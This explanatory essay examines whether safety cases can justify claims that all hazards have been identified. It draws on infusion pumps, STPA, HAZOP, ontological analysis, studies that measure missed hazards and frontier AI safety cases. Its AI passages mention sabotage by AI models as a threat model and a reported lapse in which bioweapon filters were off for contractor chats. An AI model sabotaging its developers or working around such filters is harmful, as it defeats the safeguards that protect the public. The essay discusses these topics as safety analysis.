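# Justifying the claim that all hazards have been identified when failure modes are novel and emergent

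## What is a hazard completeness claim, and why does a safety case need one?

A hazard completeness claim is the claim that the people who analysed a system have identified all of its credible hazards. It forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. The aviation, rail, petrochemical and car industries now write them too. Developers used to show that a system was safe by showing that its design followed the rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that this made developers think hard about their own systems. With a safety case, the developer must show that the system is safe, and reviewers start by assuming that it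 is unsafe. Since 2024, researchers have been working out how to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

An infusion pump, which pushes a drug through a tube into a patient at a controlled rate, is a simpler example of this logic than an AI model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended in December 2014 guidance that manufacturers submit a safety case for each new pump.

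A loss is the harm that the people responsible want to avoid, here the injury or death of a patient. A hazard is a state or condition of the system that can lead to harm under some circumstances. Uncontrolled flow of the drug is a hazard because it may kill the patient if the bag is full of morphine, even though it may do nothing if the bag is nearly empty. A failure mode is a particular way a system or part goes wrong, and many failure modes can lead to the same hazard. For uncontrolled flow, the FDA lists broken valves and a damaged line that lets gravity drive the flow, but also a case where nothing has broken and the pump stands much higher than the point where the drug enters the body.

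Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, an anti-flow valve can stick, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk. Residual risk also includes the risk from hazards that nobody has thought of. Those hazards aren't documented, so nobody can decide whether to accept their risk.

### The argument from a list of hazards

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, sketch a safety case for a hypothetical insulin pump. Their top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. They support it by going through five credible hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. (Strictly, some of these are harms more than states of the pump. Authors draw that line in different places.) Written out in full, an argument of this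 type runs as follows:

1. The analysts have drawn up a list of hazards.
2. For each hazard on the list there is a safeguard, and evidence that the safeguard brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
3. The system has no credible hazards that are missing from the list.
4. If every credible hazard is under control to that degree, the system as a whole is safe enough.
5. So the system is safe enough.

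The completeness claim is the third line. The simplified diagram that Hawkins and colleagues use to introduce the method shows it as a single assumption, attached to the side of the argument, that all hazards are "completely and correctly identified". The fourth line can also fail, since many small risks can add up to a large one, but analysts can at least add up the risks from the hazards they know about.

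Most of the visible work in a safety case goes into the second line, where engineers can test the safeguards for each listed hazard and show results. Those results establish very little without the completeness claim. Suppose a manufacturer lists only electric shock and insulates the pump perfectly. Every listed hazard is under control, but the pump may still deliver ten times the right dose. If the list were empty, the second line would be trivially true. Leaving out a hazard always makes the second line easier to support, so a manufacturer who wants to sell the product has an incentive to leave hazards out.

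The hazard list also determines what safety work gets done. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes how analysts derive safety requirements by negating each hazard. If the hazard is "drug flows when no infusion is running", the requirement is that drug must not flow when no infusion is running. Designers then build a safeguard to meet the requirement, testers test it, and somebody watches for violations in use. A hazard missing from the list gets no requirement, and therefore no safeguard, test or monitoring, unless a safeguard for something else happens to catch it. The FDA recommends a tracing exercise to confirm that every identified hazardous situation has at least one control and that the manufacturer has verified every control, but this exercise cannot reveal a missing situation because it starts from the identified ones.

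Hawkins and colleagues put the support for the completeness claim in a separate confidence argument, the part of a safety case that explains why its evidence and reasoning deserve trust. For the insulin pump, this argument includes the claim that the list of credible hazards is complete and correct, and they warn that an omission might invalidate the whole safety claim. The FDA likewise recommends a separate argument for the completeness of the hazard analysis, covering its techniques, procedures and results. Both documents treat completeness as something to argue for, which leaves open whether anyone can prove it outright.

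### "Credible" and "reasonably foreseeable"

Hardly any safety case claims to cover every hazard without qualification. Hawkins and colleagues write of "credible" hazards, and the FDA asks manufacturers to consider "predictable misuse" and "foreseeable sequences of events". A qualifier like these is necessary because a pump could injure a patient in endless ways if very unlikely events count. An analysis that had to cover them all would never finish, and no useful device would reach a hospital.

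However, calling a hazard not credible is a judgement about likelihood, and analysts often make it before the list exists. If they briefly discuss a possibility and drop it, the finished document looks the same as if they had never thought of it. Reviewers therefore cannot challenge the judgement, whereas they could challenge a low estimate if the hazard were listed.

The word "foreseeable" creates a different problem, because it ties the claim to what people knew at the time. Suppose a pump harms patients in a way that no one anticipated. The manufacturer can reply that the hazard was not foreseeable, so the list of foreseeable hazards was still complete. That may be a fair defence against blame, but it is of little use as a statement about safety, because no accident could count against it. The claim becomes testable only if the safety case states who was supposed to foresee the hazards,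 what method they were supposed to use, and which candidate hazards the analysts rejected and why.

### Three kinds of gap

The most obvious gap is a hazard missing from the list, which creates an unknown risk. The five hazards in the insulin pump example, which Hawkins and colleagues meant only as an illustration, do not include a reservoir filled with the wrong drug. The FDA has a heading for this, "incorrect therapy". Some wrong drugs would do their harm through blood sugar anyway, but a poisonous one would not.

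A list can also contain the right hazard but miss one of its causes. Hawkins and colleagues divide the risk of excess insulin at mealtimes into infusions that the patient commanded and infusions that the patient did not. Logically, these two categories cover every case. But some insulin pumps take instructions over Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definitions may leave it unclear where an attacker's instruction belongs, because the pump received a command that the patient never gave. An engineer who takes "uncommanded" to mean a motor fault will look for motor faults and miss the attack.

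Finally, analysts may list a hazard or cause but wrongly judge it too unlikely to matter, which leaves an underappreciated risk. In the same example, the authors accept the risk that patients will alter their own pumps because nobody has reported any tampering and the pump's internal checks would probably reveal it. The internal checks are a good reason, but the lack of reports is weak evidence because a patient who modifies a pump has little incentive to tell the manufacturer. The FDA's examples of hazards from use include tampering, such as by a patient at home who wants to adjust the drug delivery.

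These gaps need different fixes. Only a wider search can find a missing hazard. A missing cause may do no harm if the safeguard acts on the hazard itself. For example, a hard limit on insulin per hour prevents an overdose from an attacker's command even if the analysis considered only a stuck key. A bad estimate of likelihood is at least written down, so a reviewer can dispute it.

Whether something counts as a missing hazard or a missing cause depends a good deal on wording. The FDA names four system hazards for infusion pumps, and one of them, "infusion delivery error", covers giving too much of a drug, giving too little, giving it too late, and giving it to the wrong patient. A list that broad is nearly complete by construction. The uncertainty is instead about the causes, for which the FDA gives eight tables of examples and tells manufacturers to look for more. So a claim that the list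 contains "all hazards" means little unless the reader knows how general the entries are.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Both safety engineers and machine learning researchers speak of emergent behaviour, and they mean different things by it.

In systems engineering, a property is emergent if it arises from the interactions between parts and belongs to none of them alone. The badly placed pump is a small example, since the pump, tube and gravity each behave normally. Another example from the FDA's tables is a warning that appears so often that nurses stop reading it. The alarm and the nurses each function normally, but their interaction lets a real emergency go unnoticed. Mylius argues that AI products also have emergent properties, because a model runs alongside input filters, output monitors, identity checks and human moderators, and an analyst who examines each separately may miss what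 they do together. He recommends STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts map who or what controls each process and examine how each control action could become unsafe.

In machine learning, an ability is emergent if it appears in a trained model and nobody predicted it from smaller or earlier models. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized this usage in a 2022 paper on large language models. Here there may be no interaction between separately designed parts to examine. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, then test the model to find out what it can do.

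Emergence in the engineers' sense is a reason to study the whole system, and analysts can do so using material such as design documents and maps of who controls what. An emergent ability in a model, by contrast, may not trace back to any design decision, and last year's hazard list may not fit this year's model even though nobody has changed the product around it. Both kinds of emergence can occur together when a model with a new ability operates inside a system whose designers assumed it lacked that ability.

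### Where completeness enters safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of what a frontier AI safety case would contain. It lists four components: the scope within which the case holds, the safety objectives, the arguments, and the evidence. One example of an objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

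They expected the arguments in early cases to rely on inability, meaning that the model is not capable enough to cause severe harm, even if it tried. To make an inability argument, a developer names the ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe and works out which capabilities each would require. The developer then sets a threshold for each capability and tests the model against it. If the model stays below every threshold, the developer concludes that it is safe enough to release. The completeness claim is that the first step named every way the model might contribute to a catastrophe, and the test results are not evidence for or against it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that it is "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually, because people use frontier models for open-ended purposes.

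*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out one inability argument in detail, for cyberattacks, and its diagram shows these hidden assumptions. At nearly every level, a side-claim states that the breakdown is adequate. The template treats the claim that the developer has identified all major areas of risk as out of scope. It requires justification for the choice of attack scenarios, for example from outside experts. It assumes without evidence that the analysis covers every relevant aspect of the test tasks and every main reason why a test might understate a model's abilities. The template also divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Like the division of infusions into commanded and uncommanded, this covers every case by definition, because one category includes everything that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template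 relies on monitoring after release.

An inability argument has some protection against omissions. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the scenarios that demand the least skill. If a model cannot help a beginner with a simple attack, it probably cannot help with harder attacks either, including unlisted ones. This is an advantage over the pump's safety case, but it depends on the list including the easiest route to harm. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

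Published assessments leave the claim unstated in a different way. The AI company Anthropic organised its *Risk Report* (February 2026) around four threat models: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. It openly describes these as "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". It finds the risk low for each and, with this in mind, judges that its continued development and deployment of AI pass a cost-benefit test for society. Extending the findings on four threat models to the company's activities as a whole requires something like a completeness claim, at least for risks large enough to change the judgement.

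A later incident at the same company looks like a case of a listed hazard with an unlisted path. The company's February safeguards against weapons production included filters that screen conversations in real time, and in August it disclosed a gap in them. The filters were off for 133 million contractor chats, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A commentator's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

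Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to fail as models crossed successive thresholds, and by August 2026 this was well under way. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". OpenAI was slowing the release of a model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Developers who can no longer argue from inability have to argue from safeguards, and a complete list of hazards then matters more. A model too weak to cause the easiest listed harms is probably too weak to cause many unlisted ones, but a filter for questions about pathogens does not protect against sabotage, or against a danger for which nobody has built a filter.

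## Can any hazard analysis be complete?

In *Ontological Analysis* (2005), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asks whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know. He calls this the completeness question. It has a provable answer for some claims. For example, engineers can prove that a formally specified design meets its written requirements, because both are written in an exact notation. They cannot prove in the same way that the requirements were the right ones, because that depends on the world outside the documents.

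A completeness claim can mean two things. A list of hazards is relatively complete if it contains every hazard that a given model of the system can express, and absolutely complete if it contains every hazard that the real system has. Analysts who have shown relative completeness can establish absolute completeness by also showing that the model can express every real hazard. But to check this they need an independent account of the real hazards, and that account would be another model, which might also be unable to express some of them.

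An entry as broad as "the patient comes to harm" is not open to this doubt, but, like the FDA's broadest headings, it is little help to the designers.

### How three methods search

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) originated at the chemical company ICI in 1963. As Ladkin describes it, a team chooses a representation of the system, lists its objects and their properties, and then considers what would happen if each property went beyond what the designers intended. The team uses guidewords as prompts. *OHA-Beispiel* (Ladkin, 2010) lists fourteen, including "no", "more", "reverse", "as well as" and "late". For the flow in an infusion pump's tube, "no" suggests a blockage, "more" an overdose, and "reverse" blood running back up the tube.

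In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start from a list of parts. For each part, they write down the ways it could fail, such as a valve sticking open or closed, and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. The method suits hardware whose parts fail in familiar ways. It is much less likely to lead analysts to an accident in which every part works, such as when a pump stands too high and gravity drives the flow from it.

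STPA, the method that Mylius recommends for AI products, is meant for accidents of that sort. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, map the controls and feedback (the control structure), check each control action, and work out scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might happen or a safe command might not take effect. The third step uses a table, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives its four columns: hazards caused by not providing the action; by providing it; by providing it too early, too late or out of order; and by providing it for the wrong length of time. It is hard to think of a fifth way for a command to go wrong, so a finished table can look like proof that the analysis is complete.

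### A full table with a hazard missing

In a simplified infusion pump, the controller can do two things: run the motor that pushes the drug, and close a valve that holds the drug back when the motor is off. The analysts want to prevent injury to the patient, and the hazards they consider are drug flowing at the wrong rate or at the wrong time. Their table might look like this.

| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
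|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the motor | Patient gets no drug | Drug flows when no infusion is due | Motor starts before the valve opens, and pressure builds up in the tube | Motor keeps running after the full dose |
| Close the valve | Gravity drives drug into the patient after the motor stops | Valve blocks an infusion that is under way | Valve closes late, and extra drug gets through | Valve reopens while the bag still holds drug |

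All eight cells are full. Suppose the tube's plastic contains a softening chemical that some drugs carry into the patient's blood. No cell covers this hazard, and more work on the table would not reveal it, because the controller has no command that releases the chemical or holds it back. The tube, motor and valve all work as intended.

A defender of STPA would say, fairly, that the mistake was in the first step. If the analysts had listed "patient receives a harmful substance" as a hazard, they might have reached the tube when they worked out scenarios, and Leveson and Thomas do tell analysts to revise the hazards as later steps reveal new ones. But the four columns do not guarantee that the first step lists every hazard. The handbook calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", who decides where its boundary lies.

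A HAZOP team could well find the chemical if it has listed the fluid's composition as a property, because the guideword "as well as" would prompt it to ask what else might be in the fluid besides the drug. No guideword would help if the team had listed only flow and pressure. FMEA analysts would probably miss the chemical, since a tube that meets its specification has not failed. With each method, analysts can exhaustively search a list of properties, parts or control actions, but they have to supply that list themselves.

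### When software guarantees a full table

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which language models carry out STPA. The model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure in free text. Ordinary software then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and column. The model must fill every slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

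In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself. The software created 156 slots, four for each of 39 control actions. The model filled all of them, and every entry was linked to a hazard and a safety constraint. Tetteh and colleagues say the software guarantees these links, so they are not a finding about the model. The model never marked a slot as not applicable, which is slightly suspicious because asking about duration makes little sense for many one-off commands.

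A separate test shows that filling every slot establishes little about completeness. The researchers ran models from five vendors on three hardware systems: an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump, and a drone landing controller. All five completed all three analyses, but OpenAI's GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. For the infusion pump alone, repeated runs of four of the models gave averages from 64 to 207. The counts can vary this much because each model writes its own control structure, so a model that names fewer controllers and actions has a smaller table to fill.

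A longer list of hazards is not always more complete. When both models analysed the tool, Sonnet 4 wrote 224 entries and Opus 4.8 wrote 156, but a keyword scan found slightly fewer of the expected themes in the longer list (16 of 21, against 17). No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison, so the study gives no estimate of how many real hazards any model missed. The five models in the hardware test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be more thorough, but they would still be filling in a table derived from their own description of the system. A filled cell also doesn't show that the model considered it, because when DeepSeek-V3 returned unusable answers for eight slots, the software logged them as "not applicable" and continued.

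STPA's developers are trying to make the method depend less on the analyst. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) proposes a formal structure for the fourth step, meant to allow mathematical proofs of scenario coverage. If this works, two analysts who start from the same control structure should produce more similar scenarios. The proofs would still hold only for that control structure.

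### Writing down the vocabulary first

Ladkin thinks analysts cannot determine whether all hazards have been identified using HAZOP and FMEA alone, and he devised Ontological Analysis to address this problem. An ontology here is an explicit list of the kinds of object in a system, their properties, and the relations between them.

Part of the method is refinement, in which analysts begin with a description of the system simple enough that people can see whether it is right. They add detail in small steps and prove at each step that the new description still implements the old one. Ladkin's group had already done this for a mobile phone protocol, starting from a queue with one operation that adds an item at the back and another that removes an item from the front. The proofs that led from there to the real protocol took about 100 pages. If the proofs are correct, the detailed design omits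 nothing in the starting description, and the only open question is whether a queue was the right requirement.

The other part is a search for hazards within the explicit vocabulary. Ladkin demonstrates it on the communications bus that carries messages between a vehicle's sensors, controllers, brakes and steering. At the top level, the only objects are the bus, the interfaces that connect devices to it, and the messages. The bus and the interfaces each have one property, integrity. A message has content, size and a deadline. Five relations, such as "attached" and "sending", connect the objects. He combines the HAZOP guidewords with these properties and relations, and defines the resulting hazards in logic where the vocabulary allows it. For example, a message is lost if an interface has sent it, the intended receiver has not received it, and it is no longer on the bus.

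Fourteen guidewords and ten properties and relations give 140 combinations, few enough for one person to go through and for a reader to check. During the analysis, Ladkin calls an interface that is not attached to the bus hazardous. He also raises the possibility of a phantom message, which appears on the bus although no device was meant to send it. His final table of hazards includes neither. This is a teaching example and the omissions are easy to repair, but they were easy to find only because he had written the vocabulary down.

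Ladkin says the method rests on three "core beliefs": that a formal hierarchy is an effective way to deal with the completeness of requirements, that an explicit ontology is a practical way to deal with the completeness of the guideword search, and that good causal analysis depends on the counterfactual test of whether the event would still have happened without a given factor.

The top-level vocabulary must also include the terms needed to describe each hazard. For example, the insulation on the bus cable might give off poisonous smoke in a fire, but nothing in the list of objects and properties refers to smoke. Later stages add detail, but analysts choose each new stage by expanding hazards already on the list, so the detail gathers around hazards they already know. Ladkin has found that a hazard missed at one stage is likely to turn up at a later one, but admits that he has "no theoretical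 grounds" for this. Safeguards can be missed in the same way. In *OPRA*, a related analysis of a pressure tank, the first-stage vocabulary has no terms for a containment structure or for keeping people away from the tank, so neither measure comes up.

How well this works depends on the system. Ladkin recalls two larger projects, which Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin summarise in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*. In one, the analysts derived a demonstrably complete set of top-level safety requirements without needing HAZOP, and proved every step down to working program code. The other was a communications bus whose vocabulary started large and kept growing during the analysis. Its fault tree, a diagram of how events combine to cause an accident, ended up with about 170 events, and Ladkin thinks the analysis would probably have benefited from more people. The first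 project's requirements were still complete only relative to its vocabulary, but that vocabulary was small enough for people to judge.

### Why some accidents may be unavoidable

*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) describes a problem that a better vocabulary would not solve, which philosophers call the problem of relevance. Analysts rely on facts about how materials and machines behave, and those facts come from tests. A safety test has to reproduce every feature of the world that affects the result. The number of features that might matter is potentially infinite, but testers can control only a finite number, so they choose according to a theory of what matters. A test of one theory therefore relies on another, which may also be wrong.

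One of his examples is a soil bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn crop waste into alcohol. The initial safety tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then added the bacterium to soil that contained other microorganisms and growing wheat, and the wheat died within two weeks. How close the bacterium came to release is disputed, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the US regulator had formally approved field trials. Using sterile soil was part of a routine procedure, built on assumptions that suited chemicals better than living things.

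Downer, in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), calls accidents that result from such mistakes epistemic accidents. They happen because a technological assumption proves wrong, although people had reasonable and logical grounds to hold it beforehand. His main case is the fuselage failure on Aloha Airlines Flight 243. He contrasts these accidents with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults happen to coincide. The same coincidence is unlikely to occur twice, but an epistemic accident is likely to recur until somebody corrects the mistaken belief, because every machine of that design depends on it. Downer expects more epistemic accidents in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

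A wrong assumption can also get past an outside reviewer. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, Downer argues, one belief about the largest possible earthquake shaped both the flood defences and the models that regulators used to assess them. (He grants that seismologists arguably knew better by the time of the accident in 2011, which weakens the example.)

Some accidents come from false beliefs about how a system works. Even the best-founded beliefs may be false, so some accidents will come from beliefs that nobody had good reason to doubt. This argument is convincing for technology as a whole, where people hold a vast number of such beliefs. It does not show that any particular list of hazards has a gap. The list for a simple pump may well be complete, but nobody can prove that it is.

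### Ladkin's objection

In 2016, safety engineers on a mailing list discussed whether hazard analysis finds all the hazards it should. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) found it "very odd" that people say completeness is impossible, when analysis teams spend much of their time discussing whether they have achieved it and any decent method includes a test of relative completeness. He advised analysts to state an objective criterion, show that they have identified every hazard that falls under it, then ask which phenomena it does not cover and try to characterise those.

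For the pump in the table, the criterion would cover every way the two commands can go wrong. The analysts would add that it does not cover infection, electric shock, tampering or the chemistry of the materials. A reviewer who reads "chemistry of the materials" has a fair chance of thinking of the tube.

Two other members were not persuaded. Drew Rae wrote that the method can settle completeness only if analysts can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate. Paul Bennett pointed out that engineers need only use their best efforts. Ladkin answered that, to his knowledge, neither had ever done this kind of analysis. He wrote that people had called formal methods impractical for thirty years, while several firms had learned to deliver software that is demonstrably free of run-time errors.

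Ladkin's comparison with run-time errors supports less than he wants it to. Run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, form a closed list because the programming language defines them. A program can be free of them and still do the wrong thing. Ladkin had written that most unwelcome incidents with critical systems involve inadequate requirements.

Rae's condition is also much harder to meet for some systems than for others. An engineer can list the top-level vocabulary of a vehicle bus on half a page, but nobody has a comparable list of what a general-purpose AI model can do or what its users will try to do with it.

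Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist, used formal analysis to show that an example hazard analysis in one of Nancy Leveson's books was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had missed. Ladkin cites this episode in support of his method, and it is some evidence that an explicit vocabulary helps. But both re-analyses found something new, so there is little reason to expect that a third would have found nothing.

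### Which lists deserve more trust

Downer and Ladkin disagree less than it seems. Downer denies that anyone can be certain of having found every error, and Ladkin says that analysts can show a list to be complete by a stated criterion, so they can both be right. Downer also insists that "not all knowledge-claims are equal", and accepts that people can greatly reduce the number of accidents but cannot abolish them.

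In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981), at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, considered what makes one list of hazards better than another. Taylor wrote that analysts should know exactly which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated, and complained that the field had lacked a theoretical framework for discussing this. Taylor also examined how complete one risk analysis procedure was in practice during the construction and operation of a chemical plant.

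Suppose two manufacturers submit the same twenty hazards for the same pump. One listed what people suggested at a meeting. The other also submits its model of the pump, the search it carried out, and the subjects the model leaves out. A reviewer can do little with the first list except try to think of a twenty-first hazard. With the second, the reviewer can check the search for mistakes, challenge the model's assumptions, and ask a chemist or an infection specialist about the excluded subjects. If these checks find no problems, the second list deserves more trust than the first, even though the entries are the same.

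Naming the exclusions only works for subjects someone has thought of. If the pump's designers are wrong about how the plastic behaves, they may consider the tube, run the standard test and rule it out, leaving the hazard off both the hazard list and the list of exclusions.

How much a good analysis leaves out is an empirical question. A list missing one real hazard in a thousand and a list missing half of them are both incomplete in the absolute sense, and analysts may have filled every cell of the table in both cases. They can tell the two apart only by comparing the lists with what other analysts found or with what later went wrong.

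## How many hazards do analysts miss when this is measured?

Researchers have measured what hazard analyses miss by comparing two teams' lists for the same system, comparing a team's list with one that experts wrote, and checking whether a list contained the accidents that happened later.

Whether an analysis scores well depends on what researchers measure. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, distinguish the share of hazards that an analysis finds from the share of the expected loss that it accounts for. An analysis that misses half the hazards may still cover nearly all the expected loss if the missed hazards are minor. Most researchers count hazards, because estimating the expected loss from hazards that nobody listed is much harder.

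### One clinic and two teams

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled comparison at a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients come in for a blood test about every six to eight weeks, and the pharmacist sets the next dose.

The researchers formed two teams of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both teams worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks. The first team spent two hours on SWIFT (structured what-if technique), in which the facilitators go through the tasks asking questions such as what would happen if the clinic did not obtain its patient list. The second team spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA. None of the ten participants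 had used either method before.

The SWIFT team found 61 risks and the FMEA team found 72. Two of the researchers then looked for matches. They counted "Fail to identify need for physical examination" and "Failure to consider physical examination" as the same risk, and used a separate category for partial matches, such as when one entry was a special case of another. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the other list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Of the 72 FMEA risks, 16 had a full match, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. (The counts differ slightly because one entry sometimes matched two on the other list.)

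Some of the unmatched risks were serious. The FMEA team gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the failures it marked for further analysis. The SWIFT list partially matched five of these and fully matched none. The seven with no match included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understands a new dose. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

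Potts and colleagues also compared both lists with what the service already knew from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings. The incident investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The task diagram covered only the work that the service controlled directly, but the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations. The FMEA team discussed patients' understanding of their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood.

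This experiment cannot show why the lists differed, because the teams had different members, methods and amounts of time. But lists can differ a lot even when the method is the same. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process. The groups mapped it similarly, but they had only a few risks in common and rated the severity of those differently.

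### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and fishing again. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for hazards. If half of the hazards on a second team's list are also on the first team's list, the first team probably found about half of all the hazards.

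Suppose the teams find n1 and n2 hazards, with m on both lists. The simplest estimate of the total is n1 × n2 / m. Potts and colleagues used a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which is less biased for small samples and still gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

They counted each partial match as half a match, which gives 22.5 matches on the SWIFT list and 23 on the FMEA list, so m is about 22.75. The estimate is then 62 × 73 / 23.75 − 1, or about 190 risks. Together the teams found 61 + 72 − 22.75, or about 110 different risks, leaving about 80 that neither team found. Each team found between 30% and 40% of the estimated total.

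The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. If only full matches count, the same formula gives about 258 risks, with 141 missed by both teams. If partial matches count as full ones, it gives about 150, with 46 missed. The two researchers agreed only moderately on what matched when they first compared the lists independently.

The formula also assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find, but some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 hazards. Fifty are easy, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other fifty are hard, and the chance is 10%. On average, each team will list 45 hazards and the two lists will share 32 or 33, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 62. The teams have found 57 or 58 between them, so it looks as if they have missed about five, but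 they have missed more than 40.

Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. A hazard that neither team could have found has no effect on the estimate. The clinic's problems with family doctors are an example, because the diagram that both teams used left them out. So the figure of 190 is at best an estimate of the risks that the diagram covers.

The estimate will instead be too high if two methods steer their teams towards different hazards, because the lists will then overlap less than they would by chance. This may have happened to some extent at the clinic, since SWIFT and FMEA use different questions.

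### Two defence contractors

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) repeated this kind of comparison with professionals. The UK Ministry of Defence was paying two competing companies to develop proposals for the same equipment, to be fitted to a land-based mobile platform. Both companies had experienced safety engineers and worked from the same user requirements and safety standard. One spent 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification, and the other spent 350.

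An independent safety auditor compared the two companies' hazard logs halfway through this phase of the project. A second auditor, who did not see the first's results, compared them again at the end. The defence estimates below use the simple formula, and the clinic estimate uses Chapman's formula.

| Comparison | First list | Second list | On both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
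|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 61 | 72 | about 23 | about 110 | about 190 |
| Defence project, midpoint | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | about 84 |
| Defence project, end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | about 47 |

At the midpoint, each company had found about half of the estimated total number of hazards. Part of the gap came from optional features that the project later dropped. Excluding those features lowers the estimated total to 67.5. By the end, each company had found 85% to 88% of the estimated total, and the formula gave an estimate of less than one hazard missing from both logs.

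This is much better than the clinic's result, and the companies' analyses probably did improve. But the second auditor may also have been more generous about what counted as a match. Hazard log entries can also be broad, which makes matches easier. One company listed "human error" where the other had three entries, for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals.

Shared blind spots could also have made the estimate of less than one missing hazard too low. Both companies used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so a hazard that was hard for one to find was probably hard for the other. It is safer to treat 47 as a minimum.

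The comparison was useful even without the formula. Some hazards on only one list were ordinary, such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, and the ministry told the winning company about some of the hazards it might have missed. The auditor's comparison also showed that the companies disagreed about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but two of the others were rated "negligible" by one company and "catastrophic" by the other. Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most of the disagreements, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs.

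### Eight teams with the same blind spots

In *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator for HAZOP Study*, Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues (2026) gave eight HAZOP teams the same drawing of a vessel that separates gas, condensate and water at an oil and gas facility. Three process safety experts, each with more than 12 years of experience, agreed on 54 scenarios that the drawing supported. Each team found between 13 and 19 of them, or 29% on average.

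That percentage probably understates how well the teams did. A team got credit only if its worksheet stated both the cause and the consequence in full, and the experts' list contains many variations on the same event. For example, mistakenly closing the condensate valve appears under overpressure, thermal expansion and liquid overflow. The experts also built their list from an industry standard's table of ways that pressure vessels fail, so the score partly measures whether a team thought in the same categories as the standard.

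The pattern of omissions is more informative than the average. The experts' scenarios fell into 18 types, such as "leak caused by corrosion". All eight teams considered overpressure from a blocked outlet, but eight of the other types were missed by every team, including corrosion, erosion, thermal expansion and all the temperature problems. A capture-recapture estimate based on two of these teams' lists would have left out most of the hazards these teams were not inclined to look for, and a similar ninth team might not have helped much.

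Among these eight teams, those with more experienced facilitators tended to find more scenarios, although eight is a small sample for a correlation. However, in one of J. Suokas's Finnish studies from the 1980s, which Caseley and colleagues summarise, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

### Checking lists against accidents

Accidents can reveal hazards that every analyst missed, which comparing analysts' lists cannot do. People often summarize the results by saying that analysts find "about half" of the hazards. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write in the abstract of *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards we need* that studies made with hindsight after accidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. The abstract does not name any of those studies.

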